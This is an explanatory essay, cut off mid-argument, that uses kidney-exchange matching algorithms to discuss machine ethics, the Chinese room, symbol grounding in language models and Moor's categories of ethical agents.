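# Can an algorithm without understanding make moral decisions? Kidney matching and what machine ethics must represent about people

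## How a computer program matches kidneys to patients

A kidney exchange is a scheme in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and other countries run such schemes, using a computer program to work out who should swap with whom. Doctors, donors and patients can refuse a proposed swap, but a patient whom the program leaves out gets no kidney from that round and has to wait for another round. Kidney exchange is a good test case for machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines could make moral decisions, because the stakes are clear and the program is short enough to write out in full.

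### Why patients swap donors

A person can live with one kidney, so someone whose kidneys have failed may receive one from a living relative or friend. The other options are dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, and the waiting list for a kidney from someone who has died. A kidney from a living donor usually lasts longer than one from a deceased donor. In the official United States statistics, five-year graft survival among recipients aged 65 or over was 79.8% with a living donor and 66.1% with a deceased donor (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*).

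A willing donor's kidney may be incompatible with the patient. One obstacle is blood type. Type O donors can give to patients of any blood type, type A donors only to type A or AB, type B donors only to type B or AB, and type AB donors only to type AB. The patient may also carry antibodies that would attack the donor's tissue, which a laboratory test called a crossmatch can detect. Burnapp estimates in the slides *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme* that these two obstacles affect about 20 to 30% of possible living-donor transplants.

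Suppose a woman with type A blood wants to give a kidney to her husband, who is type B, while in another city a type B man wants to give one to his sister, who is type A. Neither donor is compatible with their own relative, but both transplants can go ahead if the donors trade places. Quartz's *How AI changed organ donation in the US* recounts that the surgeon Felix Rapaport proposed such swaps in 1986 and that doctors in Seoul carried out the first in 1991. At first, people looked for matches by hand. In 2000 the American kidney specialist Michael Rees took home crates of patient files and compared them for hours. He found no workable swap, but he saw that a larger pool would contain some. Rees and his father, a computer scientist, then wrote a simple program to compare patients and donors.

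Lentine and colleagues count 6,419 living-donor kidney transplants in the United States in 2024, of which 23.4%, or about 1,500, came through donor exchanges. Exchanges therefore supplied roughly one in twenty of all kidney transplants in the country that year. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that some 94,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney.

Most transplanted kidneys come from people who have died. A deceased donor is not paired with a patient who needs a kidney in return, so the task is to rank the people who could use the donor's kidney. The United States ranks candidates mainly by how long their organs have been failing, as Lentine and colleagues explain. An exchange cannot work down a ranked list, because each donor gives only if a particular patient receives a kidney. Whether one patient can have a kidney therefore depends on what happens to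 several other pairs at the same time.

### The compatibility graph

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard mathematical model, called a *compatibility graph*, which consists of dots joined by arrows. Each dot, or *vertex*, represents a patient and that patient's donor. An arrow, or *edge*, runs from one vertex to another when the donor in the first pair has a kidney that suits the patient in the second.

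A swap is a closed loop in this graph, called a *cycle*, in which every donor gives a kidney and every patient receives one. Exchanges cap the length of cycles, typically at two, three or four pairs, because surgeons try to operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time, and even three pairs require six operations. If the operations took place one after another, a donor could back out once his own patient had a kidney, and another pair would have given a kidney without receiving one.

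A *chain* begins when an altruistic donor offers a kidney to a stranger without asking for one in return. The stranger's own donor then gives to the next patient, whose donor gives to the next. If a donor drops out, the next patient misses that transplant but still has a donor to offer, so a chain can safely stretch over months. Quartz describes an American chain that began in 2013 and reached its hundredth recipient in August 2018. British chains have two or three transplants, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme* explains that the last donor gives to someone on the national waiting list.

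To fit chains into the same model, programmers give each altruistic donor an imaginary partner, a "dummy" patient who is compatible with every donor and needs no kidney. The chain then closes into a loop like any other. A vertex contains so little information that the model represents the dummy and a patient on dialysis as the same kind of object.

### The integer program

A *matching* is a set of cycles and chains that have no vertex in common, since no donor can give two kidneys. The program has to find the best matching, and it does so by solving this problem:

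$$\max \sum_{c \in C(L,K)} w_c\,x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c\,:\,v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every } v \in V, \qquad x_c \in \{0,1\}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $V$ is the set of all vertices, and $v$ is any one of them.
- $C(L,K)$ is the set of all permitted exchanges: every cycle of at most $L$ pairs and every chain of length at most $K$. The letter $c$ stands for one such cycle or chain.
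- $x_c$ is a yes-or-no variable. It equals 1 if the matching includes $c$ and 0 if it does not.
- $w_c$ is the value of $c$, which is the sum of the weights $w_e$ of its edges. A *weight* is a number attached to a possible transplant that tells the program how much that transplant counts.

The first line adds up the values of the chosen cycles and chains. The constraint allows at most one chosen cycle or chain to pass through each vertex. If every weight is 1, $w_c$ for a cycle is the number of patients in it, and the program maximises the number of transplants. Because the variables must be whole numbers, mathematicians call this an *integer program*.

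How hard it is to solve depends on the cap. When only two-way swaps are legal, each swap joins two vertices, and finding the largest set of swaps that do not overlap is a classical problem with a fast solution, which Jack Edmonds published in 1965. Three-way cycles change that. Freedman and colleagues note that for any finite cap above two the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to find the best answer in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of pairs. One of the developers of the British program told The Sunday Post that three-way exchanges turned a problem with an efficient algorithm into one that is "computationally intractable". (Oddly, removing the cap altogether makes the problem easy again, but a cycle of forty pairs would need eighty operations at once.)

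A pool of 200 pairs could contain at most about 2.6 million three-way cycles, and a computer can list those. Finding the best combination is harder because the cycles overlap. Choosing one rules out every other cycle that shares a pair with it, so the best combination may leave out cycles that look excellent on their own.

In practice, solvers get around this by computing bounds. A typical solver first lets each $x_c$ take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper bound on the value of any real matching. It then splits the problem into two branches by fixing one $x_c$ at 1 in one branch and at 0 in the other, computes a new bound for each, and discards any branch whose bound is no higher than the value of the best matching found so far. When no branches remain, that matching is optimal. This usually works well enough for real pools, but it isn't guaranteed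 to for every pool.

Freedman and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason for leaving some moral decisions to a computer. They say the decision is sometimes hard to separate from a computation that people cannot do. A committee could debate whether to favour one patient over another, but it could not find by hand the matchings it would have to choose between.

### Two small graphs

Two examples from the same paper are small enough to solve by hand.

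The first has three pairs. Pair 2 has a patient of type A and a donor of type B. Pairs 1 and 3 each have a patient of type B and a donor of type A. Pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but pairs 1 and 3 cannot swap with each other, because a type B patient cannot receive a type A kidney. So there are two possible 2-cycles, and both include pair 2. With every weight at 1, the program maximises $2x_{12} + 2x_{23}$ subject to $x_{12} + x_{23} \le 1$. The best total is 2, and two matchings reach it. In both, the type A patient and one of the type B patients get kidneys, and the other type B patient does not.

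The program doesn't specify which of them it will be. Freedman and colleagues write that the answer "depends on details of the solver". If the search tries $x_{12} = 1$ first, it finds a total of 2, which is also the ceiling, so it stops. It never outputs the equally good matching that would have helped the patient in pair 3. The order of the pairs in the input file could determine the result.

The second graph has four pairs. Written with the patient's blood type first and the donor's second, they are AB–O, O–A, A–AB and O–AB. The type O donor in the first pair can give to the type O patient in the second, whose type A donor can give to the type A patient in the third, whose type AB donor can give back to the type AB patient in the first. That is a 3-cycle with three transplants. Alternatively the first pair can swap directly with the fourth, which makes a 2-cycle with two transplants. Both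 need the AB–O pair, so only one can go ahead. (Blood type also permits two smaller swaps among the first three pairs, but the 3-cycle covers the same people and one more.)

When every weight is 1, the 3-cycle scores 3 and the 2-cycle scores 2, so the program chooses the 3-cycle and the patient in the O–AB pair gets no kidney. Freedman and colleagues note that one could in principle argue for the 2-cycle because saving this patient matters more than saving the two patients whom only the 3-cycle would save. They decline to make that argument, and their method chooses the 3-cycle whatever else is true of the four patients.

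### Moral choices in the form of arithmetic

Freedman and colleagues write that prioritising younger patients over older ones "would clearly be a morally laden decision". This report uses the term *morally loaded decision* more broadly, for any decision whose outcome is better or worse, fair or unfair, for someone, whether or not the decider can tell. The definition concerns the outcome for the people affected and leaves open what, if anything, goes on inside the decider. The choice between the two type B patients is therefore morally loaded, even when a sorting order determines it. So are three instructions that a programmer might give the solver: prefer the young, break ties arbitrarily, and maximise transplants.

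The preference for younger patients is the easiest to recognise. Freedman and colleagues implement it in two steps. They first solve the program with every weight at 1 and record the largest possible number of transplants, $Q$. They then solve it again, now requiring the matching to include at least $Q$ patients and using weights that depend on who the patient is, which they took from a survey of the public. Suppose that in the first graph the patient in pair 1 is 30 and the patient in pair 3 is 70. With any weights that rank the younger patient higher, whether 1 and 0.1 or 1 and 0.999, the program now assigns the kidney to pair 1. The solver would go through the same steps if the age column contained shoe sizes instead.

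Rules about age are also used in practice. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) lists the points that the American national transplant network's own exchange adopted in October 2019. A match gets 100 extra points if the patient was under 18 at registration, and 0.07 points for each day the patient has been in the program. Registering as a child is therefore worth a little under four years of waiting, whether or not anyone intended that trade-off.

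Arbitrary tie-breaking is less neutral than random tie-breaking, because a solver that follows fixed steps on the same file may choose the same patient every time. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) criticizes integer programs for returning one solution and leaving the choice of pairs to "the whims of solvers". The paper proposes a lottery over all the optimal matchings instead, designed, for example, to maximize the lowest chance of selection that any pair has. In the first graph, this gives each type B patient a chance of one half, whereas a fixed solver gives one of them a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0. Both methods produce two transplants, so counting transplants does not reveal the difference, though the patient with no chance has an obvious complaint. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) makes each pair's probability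 of selection central to its definition of individual fairness.

Exact ties are probably rarer in working exchanges than in the model, because the points are so fine. Under the American table, if the two type B patients were otherwise alike, one extra day in the program, worth 0.07 of a point, would decide between them. There would then be some reason for the choice, that one patient registered first, instead of an accident of the solver. Whether so small a difference is a good enough reason to give one person a kidney and not another is still a moral question.

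Maximising transplants is still a moral choice, though it seems the least controversial of the three and many people would accept it without argument. In the second graph, the patient in the O–AB pair goes without a transplant because choosing her would exclude two others. Someone who thinks that each patient should have some chance could ask for a lottery here as well. A lottery over optimal matchings would not help her, since the 3-cycle is the only one. But *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) also considers lotteries that include solutions somewhat worse than the best. If a coin toss decided between the 3-cycle and the 2-cycle, all three patients who compete for a place would have a one-half chance, and the average number of transplants would fall from 3 to 2.5. That is a large loss and may well be too large, but deciding whether it is requires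 moral reasoning, because it means weighing fairness against lives.

Working exchanges also consider more than the number of transplants. The American network selects the set of exchanges with the highest total points, which may not be the one with the most transplants. Each match starts with 100 points, and OPTN adds more for blood types that make a pair hard to match. For the four pairs in the second graph, the points are as follows.

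| Pair (patient–donor) | Base | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB–O | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| O–A | 100 | 100 | 250 | 450 |
| A–AB | 100 | 25 | 500 | 625 |
| O–AB | 100 | 100 | 500 | 700 |

If nothing else distinguishes the patients, the 3-cycle beats the 2-cycle by 1,175 points to 800. Now suppose that the patient in the O–AB pair is highly sensitised, meaning her antibodies rule out most donors. At a sensitisation score of 95% she gets another 500 points, which raises the 2-cycle to 1,300. The 2-cycle then wins, and two people get kidneys instead of three. At 94% she would get only 300 extra points, and the 3-cycle would still win.

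The British rule departs from a simple count in another way. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) lists five criteria in strict order. The first is to maximise the number of two-way exchanges, including three-way exchanges that contain a two-way exchange. The second is to maximise the total number of transplants. In the second graph, the 3-cycle contains a smaller swap, so the two options tie on the first criterion and the 3-cycle wins on the second. If antibodies ruled out both of the smaller swaps, the 2-cycle would win, again with two transplants instead of three.

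The British and American schemes probably depart from the simple count partly to get more transplants in the end. Planned transplants often fall through, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25* reports that 72% proceed. A three-way exchange with a two-way exchange inside it can survive the loss of one pair, so the British order of criteria may lead to more completed transplants. The American points may do the same over time by using a rare chance to match someone who might not get another. If so, the two schemes have the same goal as the simple count and differ in their forecasts. The decision is still a moral one, because someone has to judge it acceptable for a patient to lose a kidney today for the sake of a better total next year.

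That judgment is hard to see from outside. When the American points changed, UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated*, a notice from the contractor that ran the system, described the changes to users as "behind-the-scenes". The judgment is even less visible inside the program, which receives a preference for children, a reward for waiting and a concern for patients who are hard to match only as numbers to add.

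Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and one of Freedman's co-authors, told Quartz in 2018 that AI systems "don't really understand what a person is". The matching program is an extreme case. It represents a patient and a donor as one vertex, although the patient stands to gain a kidney and the donor to lose one. It has no vertex for the patient's children, or for the stranger on the waiting list who will receive the last kidney in a British chain. All of these are *persons affected*, people whose interests or claims the decision touches. Can a program that handles only vertices, edges and numbers implement morality, and if so, in what sense? What would it have to represent about the needs, choices and claims of the persons affected, and about the benefits and harms to them, to treat them as it should?

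## Whether the program's symbols mean anything

The three-pair graph from the kidney exchange can also describe three families who want to swap holiday homes. Suppose family 2 owns a mountain cabin and wants to go to the seaside, while families 1 and 3 own seaside cottages and want to go to the mountains. Family 2 can swap with family 1 or family 3, but families 1 and 3 cannot swap with each other, because neither has a mountain cabin.

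The input file for this problem lists three vertices, four arrows and a weight of 1 on each arrow, as the kidney file does. A solver that picks the swap between pairs 1 and 2 for the kidneys therefore picks the swap between families 1 and 2 for the houses. Logs of every operation in the two runs would be identical. The difference comes afterwards, when the patient in pair 3 stays on dialysis and family 3 stays at home.

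The rest of the model carries over. An altruistic donor becomes an owner who lends out her house and wants nothing in return, and the cap on cycle length becomes a limit on how many families have to travel in the same week.

A relabelling test changes what the symbols stand for, keeps everything the program operates on, and checks whether the run differs. It does not, so nothing in the run settles whether the program is matching kidneys or houses. The program treats any words in the kidney file, such as "blood type", as strings of characters. Replacing "blood type" with "landscape" everywhere in the code and the file would not change the computation.

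The test shows that the program's operations alone don't give its symbols their meaning, but the symbols may still mean something. The letters *g-i-f-t* spell the word for a present in English and for poison in German. Their shape doesn't determine which, yet on a German bottle the word means "poison".

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, identifies Fodor's target as artificial intelligence in general and *procedural semantics* in particular, the theory that the meaning of a word is a procedure that a computer can carry out. Fodor objected that a program simulating a war and a program simulating a game of chess could be identical once translated into machine code. The machine would go through the same steps in both cases, so the steps can't be what makes its symbols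 stand for armies or for chess pieces. Fodor's example needs an extraordinary coincidence, but the kidney example doesn't, because a matching program is supposed to work on any graph.

### The Chinese room

A person can also carry out a program without knowing what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that in 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a set of plain-English instructions for producing chess moves. Its operator needn't know that strings such as "N–QB7" are chess moves, or even that chess exists. A small kidney exchange could run the same way. A clerk would receive a numbered list of arrows and a rulebook, and send back the numbers of the arrows to keep. He would be making a moral decision, though he might think he was solving a puzzle.

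The philosopher John Searle built an argument on this kind of case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was attacking what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can tell without being told that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could draw similar conclusions.

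Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for choosing which characters to send out in response to those that come in. He recognises the characters "entirely by their shapes". He doesn't know that the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the characters he sends out as answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English and answers them. From outside, his answers in the two languages look equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

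Searle's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal. They pick out symbols by shape and specify what to do with them.
2. Minds have contents. Someone who understands the story has thoughts about a hamburger.
3. Form does not suffice for content. Performing the right operations on shapes does not by itself make the shapes be about anything.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

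The relabelling test supports the premise that programs are formal, and few people deny that minds have contents. The dispute is about whether form could be enough for content. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, calls it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it. The two are certainly different, but the insufficiency doesn't look like a logical truth, because one thing can suffice for another that differs from it. The word "whirlpool" doesn't mean "moving water molecules", yet the right movement of water molecules is enough to make a whirlpool. The premise that syntax is insufficient for semantics therefore needs an argument, which the Chinese room is meant to provide.

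Searle gave another reason in a 2010 restatement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Machines made of different materials can run the same program, so a description of the program leaves out any power a brain has because of its biology. Like the relabelling test, this argument keeps the program fixed, but it changes what runs the program rather than what the symbols stand for.

Searle denied only that running the right program is enough to make a machine think, a narrower conclusion than people often attribute to him. He thought that machines can obviously think, since brains are machines of a kind, and he allowed that some other chemistry might also produce thought.

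Searle's argument is also meant to cover a richer kidney-matching program, with columns for the patient's pain, her children and her chances without a transplant. Nobody supposes that the existing program understands kidneys, so the argument may seem unnecessary there, but someone might hope that the richer one would understand. However many columns the programmers add, the clerk could work through them without learning what they are about, because a column for pain would give him only one more number per line.

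### Three replies

Critics at Berkeley replied to Searle that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Anatoly Dneprov's story *The Game* (1961), which the Stanford entry summarises, describes such a system. About 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

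Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do everything in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Likewise, the clerk could easily memorise the three-pair graph, solve it on a walk and come back with the answer "1 and 2" without learning that anyone is ill.

Searle argued that the system can't understand what the man doesn't, because the system is now a part of him. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A heart, for example, has four chambers, though its owner doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a thought experiment in which Cole (1984) supposed that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they understood English. The clerk's ignorance therefore doesn't show that a larger system lacks understanding.

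Searle had a better answer. He asked what reason anyone has, apart from the quality of its output, to credit the system with understanding. At some level of description, his stomach processes information too. It is very hard to give such a reason for the matching program, because an objective and a constraint already explain everything it does. The larger system that includes the coordinators and surgeons does contain knowledge of what a kidney is, but only because those people understand it.

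The *robot reply*, which Searle heard at Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle observed that this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since it adds causal relations with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, in the computer's place. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know that, and he understands no more than before. The kidney equivalent would be a program that takes crossmatch results directly from the laboratory's instruments and sends orders to couriers and surgical robots. A clerk in the program's place would find a 0 or a 1 on his list and return a 0 or a 1, unable to tell that the first number had come from someone's blood or that the second had started an operation. The argument is convincing about the clerk, but it leaves open whether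 the number on his list stands for something about the blood even though he doesn't know it.

Others, at Berkeley and M.I.T., proposed simulating the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. Searle responded by replacing the neurons with water pipes. The man in the room follows the rulebook to open and close valves, and each connection corresponds to a synapse. Chinese answers come out at the end, but neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. In Searle's view, such a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states. He called this power biological but didn't identify what in the brain produces it, so his example won't persuade someone who thinks the pattern is enough for understanding.

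For kidney exchange, the brain simulator would have to simulate a person who understands transplants, such as Michael Rees, the kidney specialist who once looked for swaps by hand. The simulated Rees would be a far better candidate for understanding than the solver, but he would be much worse at matching. He would need hours for a pool that the solver gets through quickly, and he would probably miss swaps that it finds.

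Searle granted that if a robot had all these additions and behaved just like a person, we would find it "irresistible" to credit it with a mind until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Everyone knows from the start that kidney matching uses a program.

### Can a blood test give a symbol its meaning?

According to Searle, any meaning a computer's symbols have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. This is *derived meaning*, which a symbol has only because people use and read it in a certain way, as they do a red traffic light that means "stop". In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could have any other kind of meaning. Philosophers call this the *symbol grounding problem*. *Grounding* is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they stand for, other than a person's interpretation. Definitions can't provide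 it, because they consist of more symbols, which would need grounding too.

Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations. Some of these preserve the shape of a thing as it appears to the senses, and others record the features that distinguish it from other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this connects one representation to another without explaining how the sensory one connects to the world. If an exchange stored a scan of every donor's kidney, one could still ask what made the pixels stand for a kidney.

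The matching program has no symbol for a kidney. The nearest thing is an arrow, which stands for a possible transplant. The arrow from pair 1 to pair 2 exists because someone drew blood from a donor and a patient, a laboratory determined their blood types and looked for antibodies, someone entered the results in a database, and software compared them and wrote a line in the input file. If the solver then outputs $x_{12} = 1$ and nobody objects, surgeons will move two kidneys. The arrow from family 1 to family 2 has no such causes or effects. The relabelling test can't reveal this difference, because the test covers only the program and the difference lies outside it. The working exchange might therefore have some grounding that the program alone lacks.

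Errors seem to support this. If the laboratory mixes up two tubes, an arrow may appear between a donor and a patient whose transplant would fail. We naturally call that arrow wrong about those two people, whether or not anyone finds out.

The trouble is that the arrow has many causes. It depends on whether the donor's kidney suits the patient, but also on a reaction in a test tube and on the keys that somebody pressed. If the arrow stood for the keystrokes, mixing up the tubes wouldn't make it wrong at all. What singles out the transplant seems to be the staff, who treat the arrow as a sign that an operation is possible. (Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about exactly what a representation picks out misguided, as long as the theory does its job in scientific explanation.)

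Their own theory requires more than a causal chain. It holds that a state of a system represents something if it carries information about that thing and if selection, through evolution or learning, has given it the function of doing so. They take this notion of function from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts kept their owners alive by pumping blood, which is why there are still hearts. This notion of function also explains how a representation can be wrong, since a state can fail to perform its function of indicating something.

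The arrows in a kidney exchange carry information about donors and patients, but selection is a harder condition for them to meet. When a planned transplant falls through, nothing changes in the solver. People learn from the failure and revise the rules or the weights. The designers' choices could count as a form of selection, a possibility Coelho Mollo and Millière mention for artefacts in general. The arrow's function would then be to indicate a possible transplant, much as a fuel gauge's function is to indicate fuel. But a fuel gauge has that function because of what its makers and drivers want from it, so the meaning is still derived. Blood tests make the arrows reliable, but the staff's use of them seems to make them stand for transplants.

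### The dispute over language models

Language models are better candidates for grounding, because training shapes their internal workings. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it represents words as *vectors*, long lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether those vectors are ever about anything outside language. They first posted the paper in April 2023, and *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published the final version in February 2026.

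Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020). Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways might never notice. But the octopus has learned only from signals, and its signal for "coconut" seems to mean something only to the castaways. This is close to Searle's Chinese room, with learned statistics in place of the rulebook.

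Against this intuition, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both of their conditions. The world shapes what people write about it, so a model that learns from their text has an indirect causal link to the world. Indirect links are enough for people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium or seen a kidney, but they can still talk about both because they learned the words from others.

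Training bears on the selection condition. After the initial training, developers usually train a model further on human judgments of its answers, and they ask the judges to reward accuracy, among other things. Internal states that carry information about the world then persist because they help produce true answers. If such a model answers that a type AB donor can give a kidney to a type O patient, it has failed at something its training selected for, and facts about blood make this a failure.

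Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough to give a model's symbols meaning, without human judges. They cite Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model's internal states encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered those states so that one of the opponent's pieces counted as the model's own, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

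We can apply the relabelling test to Othello-GPT. If the transcripts had come from a quite different activity with the same structure as Othello, training could have produced the same model, number for number. This isn't a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, because on their theory what a state represents depends on its history as well as its place in the system, so two identical models could represent different things. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to doubt the theory, but the relabelling test alone doesn't refute it.

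Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues against the argument from selection. Theories of this kind gained their credibility from cases involving animals without language. A frog whose visual detector fires at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so evolution ties the detector to flies. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for producing language that human judges approve of. The judges are in contact with the world, and on Cojocariu's view the model's connection to it merely derives from theirs.

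The uranium example answers part of this, since a borrowed connection is still a connection. But a difficulty remains when the judges are wrong. If most of them believed that siblings can always give each other kidneys, training would reward a model for repeating the mistake. Its states would then have persisted because they matched the judges' opinions, and it is hard to rule out the same explanation when the judges are right. The problem also arises with frogs. Because a frog may snap at a pellet, one can ask whether its detector represents flies or just small dark moving things.

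In a Brains Blog post looking back at the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language and bodily movement. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help to choose actions that succeed in the physical world. This only partly answers Cojocariu's objection, because Cojocariu thinks living creatures achieve grounding through encounters that matter to them, and dropping a cup doesn't matter to a robot arm.

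A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, raised a different objection in the comments. Engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller to guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success of both the controller and a language model. He asked why training should give the model's states a meaning of their own if tuning doesn't do the same for the controller's. The same question applies to the kidney program. One possible answer is that engineers deliberately gave the controller's states their functions, whereas nobody chose the language model's states one by one. That difference is real, but the answer would oddly imply that symbols have more meaning of their own when their makers understand them less.

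### Meaning, understanding and good matches

Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a language model's word "kidney" refers to kidneys, that wouldn't show that the model understands what a kidney is. They acknowledge that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The case against understanding is even stronger for the matching program, and it doesn't depend on Searle's general thesis, because even someone who believes that the right program could understand Chinese has no reason to think that this one understands transplants.

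The Chinese room may show that the program doesn't understand its symbols, but it can't show that the program's matches are worse as a result, because Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone told the clerk in the kidney version what the arrows stood for, he might be horrified, but he would send back the same numbers as long as he followed the same rulebook.

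Understanding could change the result if the clerk were free to depart from the rulebook. Suppose the file lists a four-year-old donor. A clerk who knew what donors were would stop, while a program that didn't check donors' ages would count the arrow like any other. A programmer can add that check, and staff can catch the error before anyone operates. Examining actual exchanges would show how many such errors get past both the program's checks and the staff, and the number may differ from one exchange to the next.

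The relabelling test bears more directly on the quality of the matches. The two runs have the same output, but that output can be acceptable for houses and objectionable for kidneys. If the order of the input file keeps family 3 at home, few people will mind, and the family can have first choice next year. The patient in pair 3 may not live that long, so it matters a great deal to her whether a lottery or the order of the file breaks the tie. Nothing in the graph distinguishes the two cases, so somebody who knows what the vertices stand for has to decide that kidneys call for a lottery. Once the lottery is in the program, the patient in pair 3 gets her one-half chance, even if the program's symbols mean nothing except to the people who read it.

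## What it would be for a machine to implement morality

A programmer who adds a lottery to the kidney solver might say that the program now implements fairness. "Implementing morality" can mean at least four things. A machine may have effects that matter morally. It may conform to a standard that people have set for it. It may work out what to do from moral considerations, such as one patient's greater need. Or it may act for moral reasons, as a woman does when she gives a kidney because her brother is ill. The matching program clearly has morally important effects but doesn't act for moral reasons. It is less clear whether it conforms to a standard people have set or works out what to do from moral considerations.

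### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor sorts machines along similar lines in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design. Moor's examples are cash machines, which have to pay out the right amount, and devices that warn pilots when a plane is near the ground. *Explicit ethical agents* can "identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations" and can resolve conflicts between principles in a way that fits the facts. *Full ethical agents* can also make ethical judgments and often justify them, and they have consciousness, free will and *intentionality*, meaning that their thoughts are about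 things. Normal adult humans are the main example.

The matching program is an ethical impact agent, since it affects who stays on dialysis. It is also an implicit ethical agent, since one constraint prevents it from assigning a donor's kidney to two people and the cap on cycle length protects pairs against a donor who backs out. These safeguards work much like a cash machine's check that the account has money in it.

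The program is arguably an explicit ethical agent as well. Under the American points system, the aim of doing more transplants can conflict with the aim of helping patients who are hard to match, and which aim prevails depends on the facts of the case. In the four-pair example, the program chose three transplants when the hard-to-match patient had a sensitisation score of 94% and two when her score was 95%. Moor requires only that an explicit agent have general principles, or act as if it had them, and adjust them to different situations. He also allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree.

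But people had resolved that conflict before the program ran, by deciding how many points a score of 95% was worth. The program only adds up the points. It can't identify ethical information either, because it would add up points for shoe size in the same way. A cash machine with a daily limit balances the customer's wish for money against the risk of theft, and Moor counts it as an implicit ethical agent. The matching program seems to belong in the same class, though its designers built in more considerations.

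Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022) offers a more likely candidate for an explicit agent, a care system that weighs a person's autonomy, privacy and health. To do this well, the system might have to treat a closed bathroom door as a matter of privacy on most days, but as a matter of health if nobody has come out for two hours.

Moor makes the bolder claim that we can think of explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. He doesn't require them to be conscious. He recommends explaining their behaviour by what they believe and want, and adds that this can be purely a useful way of predicting them. On that approach, we could often predict the American matching program's output correctly by saying that it wants to help children. But we could predict the output at least as well by saying that it wants the highest score, without mentioning children. Successful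 prediction therefore doesn't show that the program acts for a moral reason.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects the whole scale and argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. This dispute is partly about the meaning of *moral agent*. If a moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does, only Moor's full ethical agents clearly qualify, but we can still ask how much of morality the other machines implement.

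### The calculator analogy

A calculator doesn't understand numbers, yet nobody says that it only pretends to add. Moor makes the same point with chess. A chess program isn't conscious, but it does play chess, because it receives the information it needs and processes it well. One could argue for a moral calculator as follows:

1. A device implements arithmetic if it reliably gives the right answers.
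2. It can do so without understanding arithmetic.
3. Moral questions also have right answers, which a device could reliably give.
4. Therefore, a device could implement morality without understanding it.

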